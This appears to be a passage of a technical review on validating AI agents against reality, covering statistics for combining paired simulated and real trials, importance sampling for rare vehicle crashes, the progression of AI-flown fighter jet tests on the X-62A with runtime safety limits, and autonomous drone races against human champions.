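A simulator that predicts real outcomes poorly should have less influence on the estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this by multiplying every simulated score by a weight b. Let R be the outcome of one real run and S the outcome of its simulated counterpart, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_S and correlation r. With unlimited simulated runs, the simulated average is known exactly, so all the remaining error comes from the n pairs. The variance of the estimate is

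Var(R − bS)/n = (σ_R² − 2b·r·σ_R·σ_S + b²·σ_S²)/n.

This is smallest when b = r·σ_R/σ_S. Substituting that value gives

(1 − r²) · σ_R²/n.

Without simulation, the variance would be σ_R²/n. The n pairs are therefore worth n/(1 − r²) real-only trials. For 20 pairs:

| Correlation r between paired outcomes | Variance that remains | Equivalent number of real-only trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 22 |
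| 0.5 | 75% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 105 |

A moderate correlation between real and simulated outcomes improves the estimate only a little. Without the weight, which means setting b to 1, using the simulator can make the estimate worse. If the real and simulated outcomes vary equally, the variance is then 2(1 − r) · σ_R²/n, which is higher than the σ_R²/n from the real runs alone whenever r is below 0.5.

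With k additional simulated runs instead of an unlimited number, the factor 1 − r² becomes 1 − r² · k/(k + n), where n is the number of pairs. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimate is only as precise as one from n + k real trials. Luo and colleagues came close to this limit when they estimated the closest distance to another vehicle from 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated drives. The correlation was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The simulator had reconstructed its scenes from recorded drives, which probably explains much of the agreement. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%.

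The formula is idealized. For Badithela and colleagues' first policy, it predicts that 60 pairs are as informative as about 110 real-only trials, but SureSim achieved the equivalent of roughly 80. Much of the difference is probably because SureSim's guarantee holds for small samples. Luo and colleagues' intervals can be narrower, but they depend on variances and correlations estimated from the data. When Badithela and colleagues tested Luo and colleagues' approach using one simulator in place of the real world, the intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as simulated runs were added.

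The correlation r also has to be estimated, and 20 pairs give an imprecise estimate. If the measured value is 0.9, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.76 to 0.96. The 20 pairs could therefore provide as much information as about 47 real-only trials, or as many as 250.

A more serious mistake is to use the wrong correlation. The r in the formula measures how well one simulated run predicts one real run of the same policy. Most of the published correlations in the previous section compare the average scores of different policies, and these are usually much higher because averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual runs. For example, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, but that figure can't be used as r.

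In Hickok's tabletop results, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.90 for the averages of the five policies, but only about 0.46 for the 225 individual pairs of runs. At 0.46, 20 pairs are as informative as about 25 real-only trials, compared with 105 at 0.90. The correlation for a single policy may be even lower, because the 0.46 partly reflects differences between good and bad policies.

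For very good policies, the correlation r between real and simulated outcomes also has a mathematical limit. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of real runs and 10% of simulated ones. Even if the simulated run fails in every setting where the real run does, r can't be higher than about 0.30. A simulator can therefore show quite well which settings are dangerous and still add almost nothing to the precision of the estimated success rate.

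### When failures are too rare to observe

If a policy almost never fails, a few dozen pairs will probably contain no failures at all. The real runs then give only an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

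For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 60 real runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. A million simulated runs without a failure don't by themselves lower these limits.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

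If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human one. Crash records from driverless fleets, discussed later, are therefore more informative about injuries than about deaths.

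The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If the developers change the software after 200 million miles, they can't simply count those miles as evidence for the new version. And the miles must be representative, since 275 million miles on dry motorways would provide little evidence about performance on icy city streets.

### Importance sampling

Measuring rare failures takes many runs, even in simulation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) notes that estimating a small probability p with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(p · ε²) ordinary runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate for that change.

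Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on 1 in 10,000 simulated trips. The driverless car crashes on 20% of those trips and never otherwise, so its crash rate is 2 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary runs would produce 0.2 crashes on average, so most such tests would include none.

Now suppose the engineers make the other driver cut in on half of the trips. In 10,000 runs there will be about 5,000 such trips and 1,000 crashes. Each crash must count for less, because the situation that led to it is now much more common than it should be. Its weight is the original probability of the situation divided by the new one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then

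1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 2 in 100,000,

which is the correct answer, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about 56 million runs to be as precise.

Engineers don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to find them. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones, makes similar situations more likely in the next batch, and repeats. On a simulated highway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

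Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, achieved a much larger gain by changing less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car under test. Most simulated drivers behaved like drivers recorded in Michigan, but at critical moments one of them became more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. For one driving program, about 1 in 22 of the 400-metre test drives ended in a crash, but after weighting, the estimated rate was about 1 in 6 million. Reaching the chosen precision took about 23,200 test drives instead of 141 million.

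Importance sampling can also give unreliable estimates if a few runs have very large weights, because those runs dominate the result. In a robot experiment in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the weights of 50 real runs were so uneven that the effective sample size, by a standard formula, was about 12.

Even when importance sampling works perfectly, it gives only the simulator's failure rate. In the example above, if real drivers cut in on 1 in 2,000 trips instead of 1 in 10,000, the real crash rate is five times the estimate. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is meaningful only insofar as researchers can estimate how often different road conditions and driving behaviours really occur.

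Feng and colleagues estimated from simulated traffic that their safer driving program would travel 1.54 million miles between crashes, compared with 479,000 for human drivers on real American highways, and concluded that it was better than human drivers. They checked the simulated traffic by comparing its speeds and the gaps between vehicles with real recordings. These are reasonable checks of ordinary driving, but they don't establish that simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes as often as real ones.

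In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) also checked rare events. They simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and compared the crashes with police reports and roadside recordings. The simulated crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality, and the crashes were similar in type and severity.

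This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had tuned the model to match the real crash rate and crash types. When two simulated vehicles are about to collide, the program either steers them to safety or lets the dangerous behaviour continue, and the researchers set the probability of each outcome to produce that match. A better test would be to tune the model on some years of crash records and predict the others, or to predict the crashes at a different roundabout. The simulated near misses also matched real ones closely, which is probably better evidence because the tuning was aimed at crashes.

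All the vehicles in this comparison had human drivers, so it doesn't test a driverless car or how people react to one. If a driverless car's camera fails in low sun and the simulator has no low sun, the resulting crashes have zero probability in the simulation, so no weighting of the simulated runs can account for them.

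## Moving from simulated dogfights to real fighter jets

Simulation cannot reveal a fault that depends on something the simulator leaves out, so engineers eventually have to test an agent in the real world. A mistake in a fighter jet can kill people, so they replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones a few at a time. The best-known example is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. ACE began with simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. Most of the later flights used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software.

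The main public tests, some of them outside ACE, differed in how much was real:

| Test | What the AI agent flew | Opponent, target or threat | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator | Agent won 5–0 |
| First ACE flights, December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | No score |
| ACE dogfights, 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | No score |
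| Have Remy, 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missiles | No success rate |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A | Real training jet | 27 completed intercepts |
| First VENOM flights, 2026 | Modified F-16 | Not stated | No score |

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before paying for flights, DARPA held a contest to find out whether an AI agent could learn to dogfight at all. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the simulation around JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. Eight teams entered agents, and the finals took place in August 2020.

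*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) explains the rules of the trials and the agent the team built for Lockheed Martin. Fifty times a second, each agent received the state of both aircraft and set its own ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a 2-degree-wide cone extending from the aircraft's nose; the simulation did not model bullets. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

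The best of APL's practice opponents learned through self-play. The newest version of an agent fought stored copies of earlier versions, usually the more skilful ones. Once it won a large enough share of its fights, the training program stored a copy of it, so the next version faced a stronger pool. An agent that fights many different versions is less likely to learn tricks that work against only one opponent. Lockheed's agent trained against itself and 30 other opponents. It combined three policies. One tried to get behind the other jet, and two attacked from any direction. A separate network chose among them ten times a second.

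Heron Systems won the final against Lockheed by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with accurate shots as the jets first flew towards each other. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by steering sharply out of the plane of the turn, but still lost. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

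If the fights were independent, winning all five gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 55% on the agent's win rate, since an agent that wins 55% of its fights would win five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). That limit applies only to one pilot in one simulator, and the fights may not have been independent, since Banger seems to have been adapting by the end.

The agents could be beaten. Heron's agent lost four fights to Lockheed's in the final. In sets of 100 test fights, Lockheed's agent lost 15 to an early version of itself and 26 to one of its three component policies, although it won more than 60 in each set.

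### What the simulated fights left out

DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the winning agents had unrealistic advantages, such as "perfect state information". Each agent received its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. APL designed the pilot's headset display to provide matching information, but a person reading a display can't use exact numbers the way a program can. The agents' accurate shooting probably depended on this exact data. At 1,000 feet, the edge of the gun cone is about 17 feet from its centre line, so an error of that size in the opponent's estimated position could make an agent miss.

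The rules that Pope and colleagues list also set no minimum distance between the aircraft. A jet that passed 100 feet from its opponent stopped scoring while it was that close, but was not penalised. This favoured head-on attacks, which won fights for Heron's agent and which two of the policies in Lockheed's agent had also learned. Real flights had stricter limits. Shield AI, which supplied agents for the X-62A, reports in *Autonomy for the World* (2025) that its criteria for stopping a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

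A limit on how close the jets can get makes a head-on attack less effective. If two jets fly straight at each other at a steady speed and one keeps its nose on the other from 3,000 feet, the total damage it does under the AlphaDogfight rules grows with the square of the distance the jets have closed. If it turns away at 1,000 feet, the jets have closed 2,000 of the 2,500 feet in which it can score, so it has done (2000/2500)², or 64%, of the possible damage. An agent trained without the limit would have had no reason to prepare for the fight that follows if the first pass doesn't win.

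Pope and colleagues also found that the type of graphics processor running the agent could change who won a fight. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth between processor types. Over many decisions, these differences grew until some wins became losses and some losses became wins. The researchers then trained the agent with its inputs cut to six decimal places and its actions to two, so that it would behave the same way on different machines.

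Rounding errors can help either side, so they need not change the overall win rate. But they can change how a fight unfolds, and real sensors and air cause much larger disturbances, so a real fight is unlikely to match a simulated one move by move. A fair comparison between simulation and flight therefore has to use success rates over many fights, or short manoeuvres that end before small differences have time to grow.

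### Building up to a real fight

Flight testers use a build-up approach, in which each test is slightly riskier than the last and they continue only if the results are acceptable. At first, the agent runs in a purely simulated aircraft. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, it runs with the real aircraft's computers while everything else is still simulated. This can reveal, for example, that the computer is too slow or that two programs use different units. The agent then flies limited manoeuvres in a real aircraft before it attempts a full engagement.

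Shield AI followed this sequence. Before a live flight, its agents had to kill their opponents in more than 90% of matches when attacking, and die in fewer than 10% when defending. The company also measured how smoothly the agents used the controls and how accurately they aimed.

The opponent can also become real in stages. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a jet in formation with another aircraft. The other aircraft could be a computer simulation, a person in a simulator on the ground, or a real jet. In the first two cases, the network receives data about an aircraft that isn't there, so the jet can't collide with it. Testers can therefore try close manoeuvres early, and the tests cost less because only one jet has to fly. The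 researchers also looked for commands that would be dangerous if the system gave them at the wrong time or for too long, or failed to give them.

A safety pilot in the X-62A can take control at any time, and automatic "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits are set within what the aircraft can actually do, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

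Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", and the tests were low-risk because of the protections around the agents. A good safety record on the X-62A is therefore evidence about the agent, the safety trips and the pilot together, and much weaker evidence about how safely the agent would fly alone.

### The first flights, against simulated opponents

ACE had planned to test its agents on small drones before a full-size jet. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the X-62A let the programme skip that stage and save a year or more. Agents from four organizations flew the jet in December 2022 against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. The Aviationist reports 12 flights that month, including some by a separate Air Force programme whose agents fought a simulated opponent at long range.

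ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the differences were minor, such as the jet turning slightly more slowly than expected, or serious enough that the agents lost fights they would have won in simulation.

The flights could test only part of the transfer to reality. The agents had to control a real jet, with real delays and aerodynamics, but a computer still supplied the opponent's position. Even if the results had matched the simulator perfectly, they would not have shown that an agent could find and follow an opponent with its own sensors.

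### Dogfights with crewed F-16s

In 2023, the X-62A fought F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team flew 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The agents practised defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring rule, a jet that turned away at that distance would have done 16% of the damage possible in a head-on pass.

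These flights showed that an AI agent can fly a real fighter in close combat manoeuvres with a crewed one. But Kohler gives no score, so it is unclear whether the agents kept the advantage over human pilots that they had in simulation. Gray said dogfighting was the problem the team had to solve so that it could start testing AI in the air. If safe flight was the main goal, that would explain why the announcement focused on safety.

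The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but there were few flights. Even if all 21 had included a dogfight, zero interventions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true intervention rate of up to about 13% of flights. The announcement also gives no count of automatic safety trips. The software changed by an average of about 4,800 lines per flight, so the flights did not all test the same system.

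Shield AI provides the most specific public example of a problem that appeared in real flight. During early test flights, pilots noticed that its agent closed in too aggressively when preparing to shoot, which made real engagements difficult. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits how fast the agent may approach at a given distance. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

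The problem has two plausible explanations. The simulator may have made the jet too easy to control at close range, or the reward may not have penalized an approach that pilots considered unsafe. A more accurate flight model would help in the first case but not the second. The pilots' rule could help in both, so the improvement does not show which explanation was right.

By May 2024, officials trusted an AI-controlled fighter jet enough to let Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall ride in the front seat. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the jet pursuing a crewed one at more than 550 miles an hour.

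### Limits enforced during flight

Training an agent to approach more slowly doesn't guarantee that it always will. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that proving an autonomous control system safe by traditional testing might take hundreds of billions of hours. They favour a separate program that checks every command before it reaches the controls. The program passes on safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one.

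One way to decide what counts as safe is a control barrier function, written h, which measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit. For a minimum altitude, h could be the height above that altitude. The program then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a · h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and a is a positive constant. If a is 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 feet above the limit may descend at up to 100 feet a second. At 100 feet it may descend at only 10 feet a second, and at the limit it may not descend at all. A jet that always obeys this condition never crosses the limit.

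A jet can't stop descending or turning instantly, so a margin that looks sufficient may already be too small, and h has to account for what the aircraft can do. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g · tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, this is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at the edge of restricted airspace must start such a turn at least that far away. Banking at 75 degrees shortens the distance to 1.1 kilometres but subjects the pilot to almost 4 g.

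Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a system based on this theory in the X-62A. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began a preset escape manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level turn of up to 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path, m, determines how much control the pilot keeps:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · escape command, with λ = e^(−βm).

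The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. With β = 2, the escape manoeuvre receives about 2% of the control at a margin of 2 units, 37% at 0.5, and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden loss of control.

The researchers tested the system 14 times over five flights in September 2024. They told a human pilot to try to break the limits, which included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a virtual fence and a maximum of 4 g. The jet stayed within the altitude limits and did not cross the fence, although it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

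The jet did exceed the g limits by fractions of a g. The safety system had capped the commanded g-force, assuming that the jet would approach the commanded value smoothly without overshooting, but the real controls behaved in a more complicated way. A slightly lower cap could prevent an overshoot this small. However, the overshoot shows that the safety system has its own sim-to-real gap, because its guarantee was proved only for a simplified model of the jet.

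Singletary and colleagues tested their system with a human pilot, so the flights do not show how it would work with an AI agent that had learned to fly close to the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an earlier test with a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation that used a model of the X-62A fitted to flight data. In April 2026, the HAVE HOLIDAYS project installed an outside developer's agent in the real X-62A and evaluated rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within their operators' limits, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

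Such a system also protects only against the dangers that engineers design it to handle. A jet that stays above its minimum altitude and does not cross a virtual fence can still hit another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work for the X-62A, and it would require a reliable estimate of the other aircraft's position.

### Have Remy and the claim of transfer

Have Remy was a 2025 project in which Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed developed dozens of agents using domain randomization in simplified simulators. The best moved to a medium-fidelity simulator and then a high-fidelity one, where the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights.

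The aircraft's movements were real, but the missiles were still simulated, and a computer model calculated whether each one would have hit. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then manoeuvred until the jet had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

The jet mostly behaved as the participants expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. Some manoeuvres were less familiar. James Wang, a flight test engineer, described an agent that banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This would be evidence of successful transfer if the agent had used the same odd but effective tactic in the simulator, but evidence against it if something about the real flight had changed the agent's behaviour.

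A fighter pilot, a Lockheed manager and Wang all told Aerospace America that the method had worked. They said the aim was to learn whether the agents could handle the move to a real aircraft, and that some of the missiles were impossible to evade. Lockheed went further in a statement quoted by The Aviationist, claiming "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points.

The participants saw the flights and probably had good reasons for their judgement, but they also helped to develop or test the agents. "Transfer" could mean that the jet stayed under control, that it made the same kinds of manoeuvre as in simulation, or that it evaded the same share of missiles. The public accounts support the first two claims much better than the third.

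Have Remy would have been ideal for paired trials, because the missiles and scenarios were computer-generated and engineers could reproduce them in the simulator. They could then compare how close the missile came, how hard the jet turned and whether it survived in flight and in simulation. According to Lockheed's statement, the students also gave feedback on software that measures how well an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. So some paired data probably exists, but neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has published it.

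An air force has an obvious interest in hiding how often its jets can evade a missile, so the lack of published figures isn't evidence that the results were bad. But without those figures, outsiders have to rely on the developers' own judgement.

A useful comparison would not need many flights. Suppose Shield AI's agent succeeds in 90% of its simulated attacks, then makes 25 real attacks under the same scoring rules. If its true success rate is still 90%, the chance of six or more failures is only about 3%. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the chance is about 81%. A test of this size would probably detect a drop that large, but it could easily miss a fall to 85%.

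In the more detailed accounts of the flights, DARPA reports differences from simulation, and Shield AI writes that simulated and real flight "do not match one-to-one". Shield AI's engineers corrected their agents between flights, and Lockheed says its engineers could test updates and send them to the X-62A within hours. The best-supported conclusion is that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter well enough to be useful when experienced pilots and engineers keep correcting them. It is much less clear how well an agent would do without those corrections.

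### A real sensor and more ordinary jets

The next big step was to stop giving the agent its target's position. In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT connected an agent on the X-62A to an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. According to Air Data News' *Lockheed demonstrates AI controlled fighter intercepts using live sensor data*, the target was a real T-38 training jet, and the agent used live sensor data instead of the simulated target information used in earlier tests.

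In HAVE HEAT, the agent had to steer with less complete information than in AlphaDogfight and the first ACE flights, because an infrared sensor measures a target's direction much better than its distance. But an intercept is easier than a dogfight, because it only requires flying into a good position relative to the target. The official announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), doesn't give the number of failed attempts or any sign that the T-38 tried to escape. Without the number of failed attempts, the 27 intercepts show that the task is possible but not how reliably the agent can do it.

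Testing also moved to more ordinary aircraft in 2026. The X-62A is the only one of its kind, so an agent's success in it might depend partly on its unusual equipment. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which adds a kit to standard jets. The kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. With several such jets, testers can check whether an agent works equally well in each. They can also fly more than one at a time, and Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports plans to do so within 12 to 24 months.

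### Why combat beyond visual range is a harder test

The VENOM jets will mainly serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop agents for fights between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights between AI-enabled aircraft as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in such combat.

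The most obvious difficulty is getting accurate information about the opponent. An error of 1 degree in a target's direction shifts its estimated position by about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet, but by nearly a mile at 50 miles. A distant opponent may also jam the radar, send false signals or hide behind other aircraft. An agent trained with perfect information has no reason to learn to handle any of this. If its simulator includes jamming but gets the details wrong, the agent may learn to trust a signal that an enemy can fake.

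Engineers can measure their own jet and improve its simulated version, as they did with the X-62A, but they usually have to estimate how an enemy's latest radar or missile works. A strong agent may exploit mistakes in those estimates, just as the navigation robots exploited simulated walls. Training across many possible enemy systems would help if the real one resembled some of them, but engineers may be unable to check this before a war.

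When jets fight in groups, agents must also decide matters such as which jet should attack and which should keep its radar off. Some research on these tactics has not yet been tried on real aircraft. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that simulated agents with a shared reward developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognized from their own training. It leaves three-dimensional engagements and training against adaptive opponents for future work, and lists hardware-in-the-loop tests as the next step towards deployment.

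Long-range fights are also harder to score. After a dogfight with guns, testers can use the recorded positions of both jets to work out which had the other in its sights. In a long-range fight, the result depends on whether a missile would have flown many miles and hit a target that was turning and trying to disrupt its guidance. Testers don't fire live missiles at crewed jets, so they have to rely on a model of the missile even when every aircraft in the test is real.

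## Comparing simulated and real racing against human champions

Drone races are much easier to score than long-range air combat because the result is a finishing time. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera and steer through a series of gates at 60 to 100 miles an hour. An autonomous drone with similar weight and motors can race them on the same course. Both face real physical limits, since a drone that enters a turn too fast drifts wide and hits the gate. Crashes mostly damage parts that can be replaced, so developers can fly at the limit many times and count the failures.

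These races use real drones, whereas the AlphaDogfight Trials were simulated, and the developers of one winning drone have published simulated and real results for the same policies. Racing is still a narrow test because the gates don't move and the drone's software usually contains a map of them.

### Swift and its 50 seconds of real data

Swift, the autonomous drone system described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), raced three champion pilots in 2022 using only its own sensors and computer. It estimates the drone's position, speed and attitude from camera images and motion sensors. A policy then turns that estimate into thrust and rotation commands, the same kind a human pilot sends. The policy trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. It was rewarded mainly for approaching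 the next gate and keeping that gate in view.

The researchers then flew this first policy on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system of fixed cameras around the hall recorded the drone's exact position. The recordings showed how the real drone's acceleration differed from the simulated drone's, and how far the drone's estimate of its position drifted from the truth.

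The acceleration errors were similar in similar situations, so the simulator could correct them by averaging the errors from the five most similar recorded moments. The position errors were partly random, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that generates many plausible patterns of drift, each consistent over time. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

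A comparison of methods in simulation suggests how much these corrections mattered. With simple physics and perfect position data, a controller that followed a precomputed path was fastest. With more realistic airflow or position errors, neither that controller nor a policy trained with domain randomization could complete a single lap. Swift's method completed the course in every setting, but the comparison favoured it because only it had used the real flight data. The other methods did better when the researchers gave them the same model of position errors, but they still did not finish reliably.

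Each human pilot had a week to practise on the track. Their drones carried ballast to match Swift's weight.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP world cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. If the races were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 41% to 77%. This range supports the claim that Swift was about as good as the champions, but not that it would usually beat them.

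Swift lost ten races. It hit a gate in four, collided with the other drone in four, and was too slow in only two. It had no information about its opponent and always flew as fast as it could, even when it had a safe lead. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift also had some advantages that had little to do with flying skill. It reacted to sensor readings in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and took off 120 milliseconds before them on average. Its camera was slower, however, at 30 frames a second compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras.

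### Racing in a hall without motion capture

Swift's developers used motion capture to tune the system on the race track, though Swift did not use it during the races. Most places where people might want to fly drones have no motion capture. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) compared their drone with Minchan Kim, a world champion, in two halls, one with motion capture and one without. Their drone followed a precomputed path, repeatedly calculating its next commands from a model of its own motion, rather than using a policy trained in simulation.

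| Result | Drone, onboard sensors only | Minchan Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Hall with motion capture: average lap | 4.65 s | 4.71 s |
| Hall with motion capture: best lap | 4.40 s | 3.84 s |
| Hall with motion capture: crashes | 0 (6 laps) | 5 (196 laps) |
| Hall without motion capture: average lap | 6.02 s | 5.80 s |
| Hall without motion capture: best lap | 5.92 s | 5.05 s |
| Hall without motion capture: crashes | 4 (45 laps) | 2 (63 laps) |

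The drone's lead in the first hall depends largely on one of Kim's 196 laps, which took 15.75 seconds. Without that lap, his average would also be about 4.65 seconds. In the second hall, Kim was faster on both measures. The two courses had different layouts, so the lack of motion capture may not explain the whole change.

The autonomous drone was much more consistent than Kim. In the second hall, its lap times had a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for Kim's. But three of its four crashes there were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim recovered and flew on after two of them.

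### MonoRace

In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi required every autonomous drone to race without motion capture. The organizers supplied the drones and did not let teams measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which came from Delft University of Technology. DeGeurin reports that *Science Robotics* published the research in October 2026.

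MonoRace has one camera, an accelerometer and gyroscopes. A neural network marks the parts of each image that show a gate, and another program finds the gate's corners. The software calculates the drone's position from these corners and a map of the course. It then combines this position with the motion sensors' readings, giving less weight to whichever source has the larger estimated error.

A second neural network flies the drone. It has three layers of 64 neurons, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers in total, and sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. It learned entirely in simulation. The engineers fitted the simulator to data from fast real flights and then varied its parameters at random, usually by 40% or 50%.

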